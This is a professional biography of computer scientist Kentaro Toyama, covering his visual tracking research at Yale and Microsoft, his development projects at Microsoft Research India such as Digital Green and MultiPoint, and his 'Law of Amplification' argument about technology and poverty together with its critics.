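# Kentaro Toyama: a professional biography, from computer vision to Microsoft Research India and the University of Michigan

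## Yale and computer vision research at Microsoft, to 2004

Kentaro Toyama is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan School of Information, where he holds the W.K. Kellogg professorship in community information. He began his career in computer vision, the use of computers to interpret images and video, first at Yale and then at Microsoft Research. He later turned to information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D), research on using digital technology to help poorer communities. He helped found Microsoft Research India in Bangalore in 2005, went to the University of California, Berkeley, after leaving Microsoft, and has taught at Michigan since 2015. While at Michigan, he has also commented publicly on artificial intelligence. In his book *Geek Heresy*, he argues that technology mostly amplifies what people and institutions already intend and can do.

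Toyama took a bachelor's degree in physics at Harvard and a PhD in computer science at Yale, with a 1998 thesis titled "Robust vision-based object tracking". He had joined Microsoft's research arm in November 1997, according to the company's announcement of its Bangalore laboratory (Microsoft, 2004). Visual tracking means following the position, and sometimes the pose or shape, of an object from one video frame to the next. Robust tracking was hard because a tracker could follow a face well for minutes and then lose it when a hand passed in front of the camera or the light changed. Many trackers of the 1990s had no way of finding the face again.

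### Incremental Focus of Attention

Toyama and Gregory Hager approached this problem by combining several imperfect algorithms. In *Incremental Focus of Attention for Robust Visual Tracking* (1996), they arranged tracking algorithms in layers, from coarse at the bottom to precise at the top. If a precise algorithm fails, a coarser one takes over, so the system still returns an approximate position.

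In *Prolegomena for Robust Face Tracking*, Toyama (1998) described the scheme as a search that narrows in layers. The search starts with every possible pose of the target combined with every object that might be in view. Each layer uses the current image to reduce this set of configurations. Face detection, recognition and tracking then become the same kind of operation. Detection narrows the search to faces, recognition narrows it to one person's face, and tracking repeats the search in a small region for every new frame.

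Layers are either "trackers" or "selectors". If the set of configurations passed to a tracker includes the true one, any non-empty set it returns will also include it. A selector reduces the set using a rule that takes little computation, and a good one usually keeps the target, though this isn't guaranteed. A tracker's failure is easy to detect because it returns an empty set. A selector can discard the target undetected, so the system counts how often control returns to the selector before the top layer has locked on, and declares failure after a preset number of returns. Control moves up to a finer layer after a success and down after a failure.

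The 1998 face tracker had six layers:

1. Layer 1 keeps the parts of the image that have the colour of skin. A pixel passes if its ratio of red to green and its ratio of red to blue both lie between fixed limits. Toyama chose a fast, loose test over a slower one that might miss real skin in odd lighting.
2. Layer 2 looks for pixels that have skin colour and are also changing quickly, which suggests motion. It starts at the last known position of the face and spirals outward.
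3. Layer 3 places 16 probes at the predicted centre of the face and pushes them outward until they reach pixels that are not skin-coloured. The resulting blob gives a rough size and position.
4. Layer 4 adds the main axis of the blob, and with it the sideways tilt of the head.
5. Layer 5 compares the image with a stored picture of one particular face, which somebody has to record by hand at the start. It refines position and tilt, and because it accepts only close matches it also rejects other people's faces. It works only when the person looks roughly towards the camera.
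6. Layer 6 follows five points (the eyes, the nostrils and the mouth) and fits a simple geometric model to them. This yields the full pose, with three numbers for position and three for rotation.

The system ran at 30 frames a second on a single 266 MHz Pentium II computer. It typically took 66 to 200 milliseconds, or about two to six frames, to find a face again after losing it. In the same report, Toyama surveyed published face trackers and found that most of those that measured full pose could not recover from a failure.

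Toyama acknowledged that blobs of colour make a poor face detector and that simple template matching makes a poor face recogniser. He claimed only that the combination performed far better than its parts. His evidence was a 30-second record of which layer was active while various disturbances hit the camera's view. He expressly did not assess the precision of the pose estimates, so the results cover recovery but not accuracy. He also suspected that probabilities and a training stage would improve the abrupt switching between layers, and both were central to the tracker he built three years later.

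*Wallflower* (Toyama, Krumm and colleagues, 1999) had earlier addressed a related problem in video surveillance, deciding which pixels from a fixed camera show the background and which show something new. The system again divides the work among components that compensate for one another's failures, this time at three scales. At the pixel level, a filter predicts the background's next values from past ones. At the region level, the system fills in the uniform interior of a moving object, which a pixel-by-pixel test tends to miss. At the frame level, it detects sudden global changes, such as a lamp coming on, and switches to a better picture of the background. The team compared Wallflower with eight other algorithms and reported that it did best because it handled more of the difficult situations.

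### Tracking with exemplars

Toyama's best-known work in vision is *Probabilistic Tracking in a Metric Space*, a 2001 paper with Andrew Blake of Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England. Their program compares new images with exemplars, which are training images kept as representative examples. Toyama and Blake used exemplars to avoid building a model of each kind of object by hand, which for a walking person might mean a jointed three-dimensional figure.

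Other researchers had already tracked with exemplars in two ways. One method compared the outlines in each frame with stored outlines. It worked, but it carried no information from one frame to the next, so the recovered motion was jerky and the method tracked poorly when something blocked the view. The other method used exemplars in a probabilistic model, but it handled images only as low-resolution arrays of pixels and treated noise as independent between neighbouring pixels, which is false for real images. Toyama and Blake set out to combine outline comparison with a probabilistic model.

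Outlines cannot be averaged, which is an obstacle because standard statistical tools such as Gaussian distributions and k-means clustering require data points that can be added and divided to give a mean. A program can measure how far apart two line drawings of a walker are, for example with the chamfer distance, which is based on how far the lines in one drawing lie from the nearest lines in the other. But adding a drawing with the legs apart to one with the legs together produces a figure with four legs, not a walker with the legs half apart. To choose exemplars, Toyama and Blake therefore replaced the mean of each cluster with the training image in the cluster whose greatest distance to any other member is smallest.

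They then turned distance into probability. If z is the observed image and ρ is the distance between it and an exemplar, the likelihood is

p(z | exemplar) = (1/Z) × exp(−λ × ρ)

where λ controls how fast the likelihood falls with distance and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two exemplars, alike in λ and Z, lie at distances 2 and 6 from the image. The nearer one then makes the image about seven times as likely, since exp(−1) is 0.37 and exp(−3) is 0.05. Before the comparison, the program shifts, rotates and scales each exemplar to fit, so that the full hypothesis for a frame is a choice of exemplar plus a position, angle and size. Any reasonable distance will do in the formula, and nothing in it requires the pixels to be independent.

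The program estimates the noise level λ from a set of images by finding the best-aligned exemplar for each and recording the distance that remains. Toyama and Blake showed that, if outlines vary roughly linearly along d independent directions, these distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, scaled by a factor σ², and that λ equals 1/(2σ²). The distribution has mean σ²d and variance 2σ⁴d, so both unknowns can be calculated from the mean and variance of the recorded distances. To check the method, they generated ellipses that could vary in one, two, three or four ways, and obtained values for d of 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 3.6. These are in the right order, but the third is only half the correct value. For outlines of pedestrians, d levelled off at about 5 as the clusters grew.

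Finally, the program learns a motion model from training sequences by counting how often each exemplar follows each other one and fitting a simple rule for how position, angle and size change. A particle filter, which carries many weighted hypotheses from frame to frame, combines this motion model with the likelihoods.

In the walking test, people crossed from right to left in front of a fixed camera. The motion model came from five sequences of about 100 frames each, all of one person. The system tracked that person accurately in a new sequence. With the same exemplars, it also followed a different person's gait, but not the swing of their arms. Toyama and Blake then blacked out two adjacent frames in every ten. The tracker stayed accurate in the visible frames and produced reasonable estimates in the black ones, which a method without a motion model could not do.

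The mouth test used close-up video of one person speaking and making faces, with 210 frames for training, 30 exemplar clusters and 570 frames for testing. It compared two ways of measuring the distance between images. An ordinary pixel-by-pixel distance worked for the first two-thirds of the sequence, while the person talked, but failed when the person stuck out their tongue. A "shuffle distance", which lets each pixel match the most similar pixel in a small neighbourhood, remained largely successful. The evidence for both tests is video and sample frames rather than measured errors, so it shows that the method works but not how much better it is than competing methods.

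The paper won the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision. It shared the 2001 prize with Steven Seitz's *The Space of All Stereo Images*, according to the University of Manchester's list of prize papers.

### The connection to Kinect

In the *Profile* on his website, Toyama says his vision research "laid a foundation for the Xbox's Kinect input device". Kinect, a depth camera that Microsoft launched in November 2010, let people play games by moving their bodies, without a controller. Several accounts by the engineers who built its body tracking support a weaker claim.

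The Xbox group had a prototype by September 2008. It predicted the player's pose in each frame from the frame before and, like earlier trackers, was not robust. Jamie Shotton, then a new researcher at Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory, recalled in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Alumnus Dr Jamie Shotton and the development of Kinect for Xbox 360* that it typically lost the player every five or ten seconds, and that the player then had to stand in a T-shape to restart it. Fitzgibbon (2011), another member of the Cambridge team, calculated in the slides *Blue Skies, Ground Truth* that if tracking fails in one frame out of a thousand, the chance of a failure within one minute at 30 frames a second is 83.5%. The team decided to work out the pose from each image alone, without the kind of motion model that had kept Toyama and Blake's tracker working during the black frames.

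The Kinect team did try exemplars. In his slides, Fitzgibbon lists the 2001 paper as background, then advises trying nearest-neighbour matching first. Shotton and his colleagues used chamfer matching to compare the player's whole body with a library of training images, and copied the known pose of the closest one. This gave them a coarse pose, but a finer one needed far too many exemplars, because every position of the left arm can occur with every position of the right arm, and so on through the body. Fitzgibbon and Shotton (2011), in *Computer Vision Advances*, put the number of combinations of pose, shape and size at about 10¹³. Toyama and Blake had warned in 2001 that exemplar sets can grow exponentially with the complexity of the object, but added that their motion model kept the problem in check. The Kinect team had no motion model to limit that growth.

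Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images*, divided the body into 31 parts rather than matching it whole. They trained decision trees to label every pixel with the part it probably belonged to. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to differences in depth around the pixel. Clusters of pixels with the same label then indicate where the joints are. The method took 5 milliseconds a frame, compared with 500 for whole-body chamfer matching. Only the final stage uses tracking over time, fitting a skeleton to the joints using constraints from earlier frames, as Kohli and Shotton (2012) explain in *Key Developments in Human Pose Estimation for Kinect*.

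Blake co-wrote the 2011 paper, but its 44 references do not include his work with Toyama. For chamfer matching, it cites Dariu Gavrila, an earlier researcher whose outline method Toyama and Blake had built on. The best support for Toyama's version comes from *The Motion Tech Behind Kinect* (2011), an article from the IEEE publication *The Institute* that survives as a blog repost. It describes the 2001 paper as a breakthrough in Blake's long work on motion tracking, but one that "alone wasn't enough" for Kinect. That seems about right. The Cambridge team started from research that included the 2001 paper, and they tested a related method before giving it up. The part of Kinect that solved the problem came from Shotton's work on object recognition.

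Toyama had left computer vision long before that project. In 2002 he taught calculus to the first class of Ashesi University in Accra, Ghana. His research at Microsoft had also expanded into multimedia and geographic information systems by December 2004, when the company named him assistant managing director of its new laboratory in Bangalore.

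## Microsoft Research India and its development projects, 2005 to 2009

The laboratory was largely the idea of P. Anandan, a computer vision researcher who had founded Yale's vision group and had been Toyama's colleague at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. In December 2003 Anandan returned from a trip to India and described what he had seen to Dan Ling, a Microsoft vice president, who encouraged him to propose a laboratory there. The two toured five Indian cities in March 2004, and Microsoft announced the plan on 1 December 2004. Kapil Sibal, India's minister of state for science and technology, inaugurated the laboratory on 12 January 2005 (Microsoft, 2005). Anandan was managing director, and Toyama was his deputy.

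Toyama has said that he went because he was uneasy about making gadgets for rich people. In a feature for the laboratory's opening (Microsoft, 2005), he said he had agreed as soon as Anandan asked, partly because Anandan cared about how his colleagues developed. Microsoft planned to employ about two dozen scientists, interns and support staff in the first year. According to Toyama, the laboratory later grew to more than 60 full-time research staff.

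Research began in four areas: multilingual computing, geographic information systems, sensor networks and technology for emerging markets. Toyama led the last as head of the Technology for Emerging Markets group. On his first trip to India, he had visited villages with shared computer centres. He recalled to Microsoft (2009) that the industry knew what it could do with technology but "didn't have the first clue" about how to help a farmer in a remote village. He therefore wanted colleagues trained in studying people's daily lives, and the group had social scientists work alongside engineers. Its researchers typically spent months in a slum, school or village, built a rough prototype, took it back to the same people and changed it. Where they could, they then compared the result with what people already used.

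Less technology sometimes worked better. In one study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rural health workers held mock interviews with patients and sent in the data by mobile phone. They made errors in about 5% of entries using common phone interfaces, but in only about 0.5% when they rang a human operator. The sample was small, but at least one tuberculosis treatment centre therefore changed its plans to use a live operator. Toyama later concluded that most of the group's projects had no lasting effect, though several left useful evidence about when computers help poor communities.

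### Rural telecentres

A telecentre is a public place with shared computers. In rural India it was usually a kiosk whose operator charged small fees for services such as sending an email or typing a letter. Governments, companies and charities hoped that kiosks would also bring farming advice, health care and banking to poor villages. In *Review of Research on Rural PC Kiosks*, Kuriyan and Toyama (2007) reviewed three years of kiosk studies, mostly in India. Researchers had surveyed 300 kiosks and 1,000 customers and non-customers, interviewed 100 operators, visited 200 kiosks and logged computer use at 13.

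Villagers mostly wanted the computers for purposes other than development. At some kiosks that offered a range of services, those for farming, health, government and other development purposes made up less than 10% of use. Digital photography, desktop publishing and games were much more popular. The typical user was a young man, better off and better educated than his neighbours. Only four kinds of kiosk seemed to survive consistently: computer schools, ordinary internet cafés, photo shops, and offices for government business such as birth certificates. The government offices attracted enough customers only if the state closed every other way of getting the same service.

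Toyama, Renee Kuriyan and Isha Ray studied Akshaya, a franchise of kiosks in the state of Kerala whose operators had to serve the poor and cover their own costs. Poor families needed a lot of outreach and felt uncomfortable in a smart-looking shop. Wealthier customers, who could pay, expected modern equipment and were reluctant to visit a place for the poor. Kuriyan and Toyama compared the operator's task to running a soup kitchen in the same space as a five-star restaurant. About a third of the 65 households the team interviewed had used an Akshaya centre.

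Almost every successful kiosk depended on an unusually energetic operator, who often had strong ties to a town and another business to subsidise the kiosk. Kuriyan and Toyama wrote, "However good the technology, people still matter!" The researchers identified these qualities in people who had already succeeded, so the finding is less useful for choosing operators in advance. They also warned that, because of sampling biases, even their large samples did not guarantee statistical significance.

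### Warana Unwired

One well-known kiosk project served the farmers of the Warana sugar cooperative in western India. It began in 1998 with between 54 and 70 village kiosks, which were meant to provide crop prices, land records, pest advice and internet access. Seven years later, according to Anderson's (2008) lecture slides, *Computing and the Developing World*, the project had achieved only a fraction of this and was very expensive to maintain. Farmers mainly used the kiosks to find out how much of their sugar cane the factory had processed. The operator requested a report, which arrived after a day or two.

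Toyama's group asked whether text messages could do the same job. In its system, the kiosk operator typed a short coded message on a cheap mobile phone. A smartphone at the factory turned the message into a database query and sent the answer back to the operator, who handwrote and stamped a receipt. A query took two minutes. In a pilot in seven villages, farmers used the phones about as much as they had used the computers and asked the group to extend the scheme. The pilot left the kiosks and their computers in place, so it tested a replacement for the PC but not for the operator. The results cover speed and use but not farmers' incomes.

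### MultiPoint

In India's poorer government schools, up to ten children might crowd around one donated computer. The child with the mouse learned while the others lost interest. Udai Singh Pawar, an assistant researcher in the laboratory, worked with Toyama and others on software that let several mice share a PC, each with a different coloured cursor. They first called it Multimouse and later MultiPoint. They had to write a new mouse driver for Windows, as well as new games because single-user programs didn't suit groups.

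Knies reported in *Multimouse Makes Computer Learning a Communal Experience* that children in early trials at three Bangalore schools understood the idea immediately. Even those without a mouse paid more attention, apparently because the mice changed hands more often and these children expected a turn soon.

A larger experiment, *Multiple mice for retention tasks in disadvantaged schools*, tested whether children learned anything. In it, 238 children from poor households in rural India had to remember English vocabulary. Some had a computer to themselves, some shared a computer and one mouse, and some worked in groups of five with a mouse each. Overall, the children with a mouse each learned about as many words as those who worked alone. Boys' learning varied significantly between the arrangements, while girls learned at similar rates in all of them. In *Multiple Mice, One PC*, Toyama explained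 that when children competed, some, particularly boys, turned the exercise into a test of fast reactions and learned little, and that they needed a version that required cooperation.

Toyama illustrated the saving with the example of a $500 computer shared by five children, each with a $5 mouse, which costs $105 a child. He limited the claim about learning to simple vocabulary tasks. The saving also depended on developers writing lessons for several mice, so Microsoft released a free software kit for them.

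### Text-free interfaces

Indrani Medhi, another researcher in the group, wanted to design software that people who could not read and had never used a computer could operate without help. *Text-Free User Interfaces for Illiterate and Semiliterate Users* (Medhi, Sagar and Toyama, 2007) described more than 180 hours of work with about 80 people in three Bangalore slums. Most of the women there did housework for other families. Some had seen their employers' computers but were forbidden to touch them, even to clean them. They often stayed in badly paid jobs because they did not know of better ones, so the team built a mock job-search program, and later a city map.

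The programs used pictures, a recorded voice that named whatever the user pointed at, and numerals, which most of the women could read. Much of the work was finding out how people understood the pictures. Users thought a drawing of a kitchen meant a place until the team added steam from a kettle, and then they understood it as cooking. The women took the usual symbol for a house to be a village hut and did not expect an employer to live in one, so the team drew an apartment block. Two clock faces showing the start and end of a shift confused Muslim users, who tended to read time from right to left, until the team joined the clocks with an arrow.

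To test the job program, the team asked four women individually, and two groups of five, to find the best-paid job in their neighbourhood and report the employer's address. Nobody could do this with an ordinary text version. With the text-free version, one group and none of the individuals succeeded without spoken help instructions, while both groups and three of the four individuals succeeded with them. The same people tried all three versions, in random order, so some may have learned from an earlier attempt. Medhi and colleagues acknowledged that the numbers were too small for statistical significance and that they had not reached their goal of software that needs no assistance. Some of the women also doubted that a machine could know about jobs at all, a problem that better pictures could not solve, and one refused to continue the test. The team next added short dramatised videos showing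 how the information got into the computer.

### Digital Green

Digital Green became the group's best-known project. It began in 2006, according to Rikin Gandhi, a researcher at the laboratory, and was meant to improve agricultural extension, the service that sends trained agents to teach farmers better methods. India had more than 100,000 such agents, but each was responsible for a very large number of households, and agents tended to concentrate on richer farmers, who were more willing to experiment. Gandhi spent over 200 days of one year in the field with GREEN Foundation, a charity that promotes sustainable farming in the state of Karnataka.

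He and his colleagues first spent about six months trying out different kinds of video in two villages. Gandhi, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2009) reported in *Digital Green* that farmers quickly judged the people on screen by their speech and clothes, and trusted neighbours more than experts. If nobody led the session, the audience often left long before the end. Even a good session was rarely enough by itself. After one video about growing azolla, a water fern that farmers can add to animal feed, 12 of the 16 viewers wanted to try it. Three succeeded on their own, three asked for a visit to check their work, and six needed full-time supervision.

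The system that came out of these trials begins when somebody films a lesson that would have happened anyway, in which an extension agent teaches a local farmer a new technique in the field. Every video covers a short overview, the materials and their cost, the steps, the benefits, and answers to common questions, in that order. An editor checks the footage, sends the crew back for anything missing, and puts the result on a DVD.

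A mediator, who lives in the village and works part-time, then shows the videos on a shared television at least three evenings a week. Between 20 and 30 farmers gather at a temple, a bus stand or somebody's house. The mediator stops to ask questions, repeats difficult parts, and encourages farmers who appear in the video to talk about their experience. The first videos cover techniques that bring quick results, because farmers want some proof before they try slower ones. The mediator also records who attends, who is interested and who later adopts the technique, and tells the charity's agents who needs a visit. Some farmers took up a practice so that they could appear on television.

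Gandhi and colleagues tested the system for 13 months, from April 2007 to April 2008, in 16 villages with 1,470 households. In eight villages, GREEN Foundation's agents made their usual visits, about one day a week. The other eight had videos as well as visits. The team tried to balance the two groups for population, irrigation and the charity's earlier work there. Agents promoted the same seven kinds of practice in both, including composting, seed treatment and kitchen gardens. By the end, 85% of farmers in the video villages had adopted at least one new practice, compared with 11% in the others.

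The team also planned a comparison with a version that kept the mediator but replaced the videos with posters. Anderson gives results for all three:

| Method | Cost per village per year | Farmers adopting at least one practice | Cost per adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extension | $840 | 11% | $38.18 |
| Mediator with posters | $490 | 59% | $4.14 |
| Digital Green | $630 | 85% | $3.70 |

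If the villages were comparable, regular meetings held by a local person account for about two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary extension, and video accounts for the rest. This fits the team's view that people and social dynamics made the system work, and that technology could amplify the work of a good extension agent.

The cost comparison assumes a village of 200 households, but Gandhi and colleagues describe the trial villages as having 50 to 80. With 65 households, the same spending and adoption rates would give about $11 per adoption for Digital Green and $117 for ordinary extension. Digital Green's advantage would still be tenfold, but each adoption would cost about three times as much as originally calculated. The saving also depends on an estimate that agents spent 80% of their time persuading farmers in ordinary villages and only 20% in video villages.

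The 85% figure is also open to doubt. The mediators who kept the adoption records earned up to $30 a month according to performance targets, though the charity's agents made random checks every week. The villages were few and close together. The trial counted adoptions but did not measure harvests or incomes, and Gandhi and colleagues called the results preliminary. Harvin (2013), in *Delivering Extension Services through Participatory Videos*, gave a typical adoption rate of 44% among farmers who received video training, about half the trial's figure but four times the rate for ordinary extension.

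Toyama helped Digital Green become an independent non-profit in 2008, and Gandhi went on to run it. Toyama also worked on a much larger evaluation with the economists Tushi Baul, Dean Karlan and Kathryn Vasilaky. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the results in *Video-based support for small-scale farmers around the world*. The researchers randomly chose 280 villages in Bihar to see videos at their farming meetings, while 120 had the same kind of meetings without videos. The videos taught the system of rice intensification, a method of growing rice that uses less water but involves many steps. Because both groups held meetings, the evaluation tested video more directly than the 2007 trial had.

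After one year, yields were 12 to 18% higher in the video villages than in the others, and estimated profits were 9 to 24% higher. The effects were smaller after two years. The average extra profit was about 16 times the extra cost of the videos. But the videos did not increase adoption of the rice method they taught, which makes the higher yields hard to explain. The researchers had not measured whether farmers adopted part of the method or how well they carried out each step, so the videos may have improved farmers' technique in ways the study missed.

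By contrast, a second randomised evaluation, in Ethiopia, found that videos increased farmers' knowledge and adoption of the techniques, but that in the short term their yields were no higher than under conventional extension. J-PAL attributes the lack of a yield gain to measurement error and to weaknesses in the techniques themselves. Together, the studies support video as a cheap way to improve extension, though its effect on yields seems to depend on which techniques the videos teach.

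Digital Green now works in twelve countries and has reached 7.2 million farmers, by J-PAL's count. It is also developing AI tools, including Farmer.Chat, a digital assistant it is evaluating in Kenya with the research institute IFPRI. It is considering how human extension agents can take over when the AI reaches its limits.

### The ICTD conference

Researchers had no obvious place to publish work of this kind, since it was partly computer science and partly economics or anthropology. In 2006 Toyama co-founded the International Conference on Information and Communication Technologies and Development (ICTD) with AnnaLee Saxenian, dean of the School of Information at Berkeley, and Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The first meeting took place at Berkeley that May, and Pawar, Joyojeet Pal and Toyama presented their work on multiple mice there.

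The conference met in Doha in April 2009, with Bill Gates as a keynote speaker and six papers by Microsoft researchers on the programme. Before the meeting, Toyama told Microsoft that giving computers to a bad school would not rescue its students. He thought it better to start with a strong school and see whether a laptop could "amplify what that school is doing". This was an early form of the idea he later called the Law of Amplification.

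## Leaving Microsoft, UC Berkeley and the amplification argument, 2009 to 2015

Toyama left Microsoft because he no longer believed that building technology could bring about the social changes he wanted. In Bangalore he had overseen or joined more than 50 projects. He told Hindi (2026), for the profile *Are we doomed by AI?*, that most succeeded as research but had no real-world impact. He said the obstacles were human: people lacked education or training, organisations were dysfunctional or corrupt, and some leaders did not care about the people they served.

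He gave examples in an interview with Bergstein (2015), *Putting Technology in Its Place*. The Indian government often called teachers away from their schools for other official work, a problem computers could not fix. Bringing a laptop and an internet connection to a poor rural clinic made only a "thin, superficial change". By Toyama's own assessment, which was not a formal evaluation, very few of the projects worked well enough for the team to want to expand them.

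*Tech support?* in MIT News dates Toyama's work at Microsoft Research India from 2005 to 2009, while Hindi writes that he spent more than five years in India. The accounts roughly agree if he moved in late 2004, the year Bergstein gives, and stayed until about the end of 2009.

By February 2010 he had a research post at Berkeley's School of Information. Stanford CDDRL's *Kentaro Toyama*, a summary of a talk he gave that month, calls him a visiting scholar, while his website calls him a researcher. He was still there in May 2011, when he spoke to a network of development organisations, according to Global Washington's *Technology magnifies intent and capacity* (2011). He also spent a few years consulting before his book *Geek Heresy* came out in 2015.

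### How the argument developed

Toyama began making the amplification argument before he left Microsoft. In *The Human Impact on Innovation*, a post he wrote as assistant managing director of the laboratory, he said that the more he understood ICT4D, the more it disappeared. Technology "amplifies, empowers, and inspires", he wrote, but people still have to learn to read, save money or protest against injustice. He later dropped the idea that technology inspires.

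At Stanford he listed myths about technology and development. One was that poor people mainly lack information. A farmer who can reach an expert by computer may still be unable to read or to get goods to market. Another was that people will use a good service once it exists. An Indian eye hospital offered free cataract operations and paid all the related costs, but 10% of the people offered one refused.

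His essay "Can Technology End Poverty?" led a forum in the magazine *Boston Review* in late 2010, with eight replies, according to Inside Higher Ed. He called technology "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity". He also wrote a satirical blog as the "ICT4D Jester", who discussed Toyama in the third person. In *Boston Review* (2010), the Jester joked that the essay had stolen a heart already beating in his own ribcage. The blog was still active in August 2013, when *Internet.org and Why Facebook Is the Matrix* (2013) dismissed Facebook's plan to connect five billion more people as pointless for development.

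*Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011), the academic version of the argument, draws on three earlier bodies of work. Philip Agre had argued that the internet changes nothing in politics on its own but can amplify existing forces. Mark Warschauer had found that computers could improve well-run schools but either did nothing for struggling ones or harmed them. In 1970 Phillip Tichenor and colleagues found that better-off people absorbed more of the information in the mass media, which widened gaps in knowledge. Toyama combined these ideas into a theory of ICT4D and added an explanation of how amplification happens.

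In *Geek Heresy* he called the idea the Law of Amplification. Benetech's *Geek Heresy* (2016) quotes it as "technology's primary effect is to amplify human forces". Toyama's book extends the argument to "packaged interventions". Aidnography's *Geek Heresy (book review)* (2015) quotes his definition, which includes any technology, idea or policy that offers an "easily replicable partial solution" to a social problem. Toyama told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that people at his talks had suggested the extension. They had seen good entrepreneurs build businesses with small loans, while the poorest borrowers often had nothing left after repaying.

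### The Law of Amplification

The argument has five steps:

1. People and institutions have intent, which is what they want to do, and capacity, which is how well they can do it.
2. Technology multiplies their capacity in the direction of their intent. It does not add a fixed benefit wherever somebody installs it.
3. Technology therefore cannot replace intent or capacity that is missing, and it makes harmful intent more effective.
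4. Because people differ in capacity, the same technology gives more to those who already have more.
5. Capable, well-intentioned institutions are scarcest in the places that development projects most want to help, so technology achieves least there.

Suppose two schools have capacities of 2 and 10, and the same software multiplies both by 1.5. Their capacities rise to 3 and 15, and the gap between them grows from 8 to 12. If the software had instead added 1 to each school's capacity, the gap would have stayed at 8.

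In this example the better school remains five times as capable as the weaker one. Toyama makes the stronger claim that technology makes the rich "proportionately richer", which is true only if the better school also gets a larger multiplier.

A school with a capacity of zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier. If intent is harmful, the number is negative, so a multiplier of 1.5 turns −2 into −3. Toyama's examples of harmful intent include corrupt officials, and men in Uganda who used mobile phones as tools of sexual exchange.

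Toyama argues that computers can harm a weak but well-meaning school because they use up money and attention. If they only multiplied the school's small capacity, it should still improve a little. One Laptop per Child, a programme to give cheap laptops to children in poor countries, originally expected governments to spend $100 million on a minimum order of a million machines. In *Kentaro Toyama Responds*, his reply to the forum, he also cited randomised trials by the economist Leigh Linden in India and Colombia, in which computers helped when they supplemented a teacher's lessons but hurt when they replaced the teacher.

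### Why equal access can widen gaps

Toyama identified differences in access, capacity and motivation as the three mechanisms of amplification.

Access is unequal because technology costs money to buy, run and repair, and because companies design for customers who can pay. Africa has more than 2,000 languages by one estimate, but almost all the software used there is in European languages. People don't buy products that don't suit them, so companies have even less reason to design for them. Giving the equipment away solves only part of the problem. Indian telecentres usually stood in the busy, upper-caste part of a village, which kept lower-caste people out.

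Toyama explained capacity with a thought experiment. An academic researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village each have an internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of education, contacts and confidence. Since the computers are identical, the difference must come from the people.

Motivation matters because people choose what to do with a device. Young men mostly used village computers for entertainment, as they did at the kiosks. Toyama thought this was normal, since well-paid office workers rarely spend their evenings looking up career advice on their phones. But he thought poverty could also discourage people from trying to improve their lives. On a half-acre farm, pests, the weather and the seed merchant may affect the harvest more than hard work does, so a child growing up there may reasonably conclude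 that effort is pointless.

He offered television as a historical precedent. In 1964 Wilbur Schramm, a founder of communication studies, hoped it would transform schools and farming in poor countries. By 2011 about half of Indian households had a television, but illiteracy and poverty persisted. The comparison is weak evidence, because nobody knows how India would have fared without television.

Toyama used the same theory to explain why Digital Green succeeded. He told Bergstein that many of the farmers already had televisions and saw agricultural programmes but did not act on them. Digital Green instead amplified an existing extension system and got farmers to discuss what they saw. In his *Boston Review* essay, he wrote that the number of groups already doing good extension work, not the supply of camcorders, limited Digital Green's spread.

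This is why he called large-scale distribution of technology the "myth of scale". A government can buy 100,000 computers much more easily than it can give 100,000 children a good education. Benetech, a non-profit technology developer, found the point useful for explaining why pilots often succeed and later expansions fail, because a pilot usually has the best partners and staff. Toyama advised funders to find institutions that already work and design technology to support them. Otherwise, he advised them to invest first in whatever is most lacking, which he thought was human capacity in the poorest countries.

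### Objections from the Boston Review forum

Nicholas Negroponte, who founded One Laptop per Child, disagreed most sharply. In a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in December 2010, he blamed the failure of technology projects on poor execution. This does little to weaken Toyama's thesis, since executing a project well takes capable people. Negroponte put the cost of a laptop at about $1 per child per week. Rachel Glennerster, then director of J-PAL, compared this with treating children for intestinal worms, which improves attendance and achievement for about 50 cents a year. Toyama later told Bergstein that most randomised trials of the laptops had found no gain in test scores or attendance.

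Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, agreed in Boston Review that technology amplifies motives and abilities, but argued that neither can be understood apart from a particular technology. His three-year-old son, for example, could find and play a game on an iPhone. Fung therefore proposed "affirmative-action engineering", or designing tools of special value to the poor. He cited Ushahidi, a platform that activists first used to map election violence in Kenya.

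Toyama replied that powerful tools have many uses, and that rich, skilled and well-connected people will make better use of them. A website for complaints achieves nothing if the government does not intend to act on them. In *Baseball Analogies*, The Jester (2010) compared Fung's proposal to giving the worst baseball players the best bats, which would help them less than food and batting lessons would.

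That reply concedes part of Fung's case. If only the weaker school in the illustration gets the software, the gap shrinks from 8 to 7. Pedro Ferreira, a reader of the blog, similarly argued that because wealthy people already have technology, projects for the poor might slow the widening of the gap. Toyama accepted that this could happen when the institutions behind a project are committed to the poor.

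He also admitted that vaccines, which Glennerster had raised at MIT, were a partial counterexample, because it is hard to do harm with an effective vaccine. He argued that vaccines still depend on human capacity, since 1.4 million children under five were dying each year of diseases that vaccines prevent. But the example supports Fung more than Toyama allowed, because a vaccinated child needs no skill or motivation to benefit. Good design can therefore reduce how much capacity users need, even if somebody still has to deliver the technology.

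### Whether technology can change intent

Toyama wrote in his reply to the forum that expecting technology to create intent is "wishful thinking". Ferreira doubted that a society has a single intent to amplify. He wrote that where a militia rules, its members and the people they oppress want different things. A technology that strengthens one side can shift the balance of power and so change what the society as a whole does. Toyama's theory can accommodate this, because Agre had already written that amplified forces might change something, but the outcome becomes much harder to predict.

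Toyama's 2011 paper contains evidence that technology can also affect individuals' motives. It cites research suggesting that cable television empowered rural women in India, and that programmes with urban values changed attitudes in villages. Amplification can explain the effect of soap operas that a charity makes to promote health, because television amplifies the charity's intent. It explains the effect of commercial television less well, because the makers mainly want an audience. The evidence fits the claim that technology mostly amplifies existing intent, but it also suggests that technology sometimes creates new intent.

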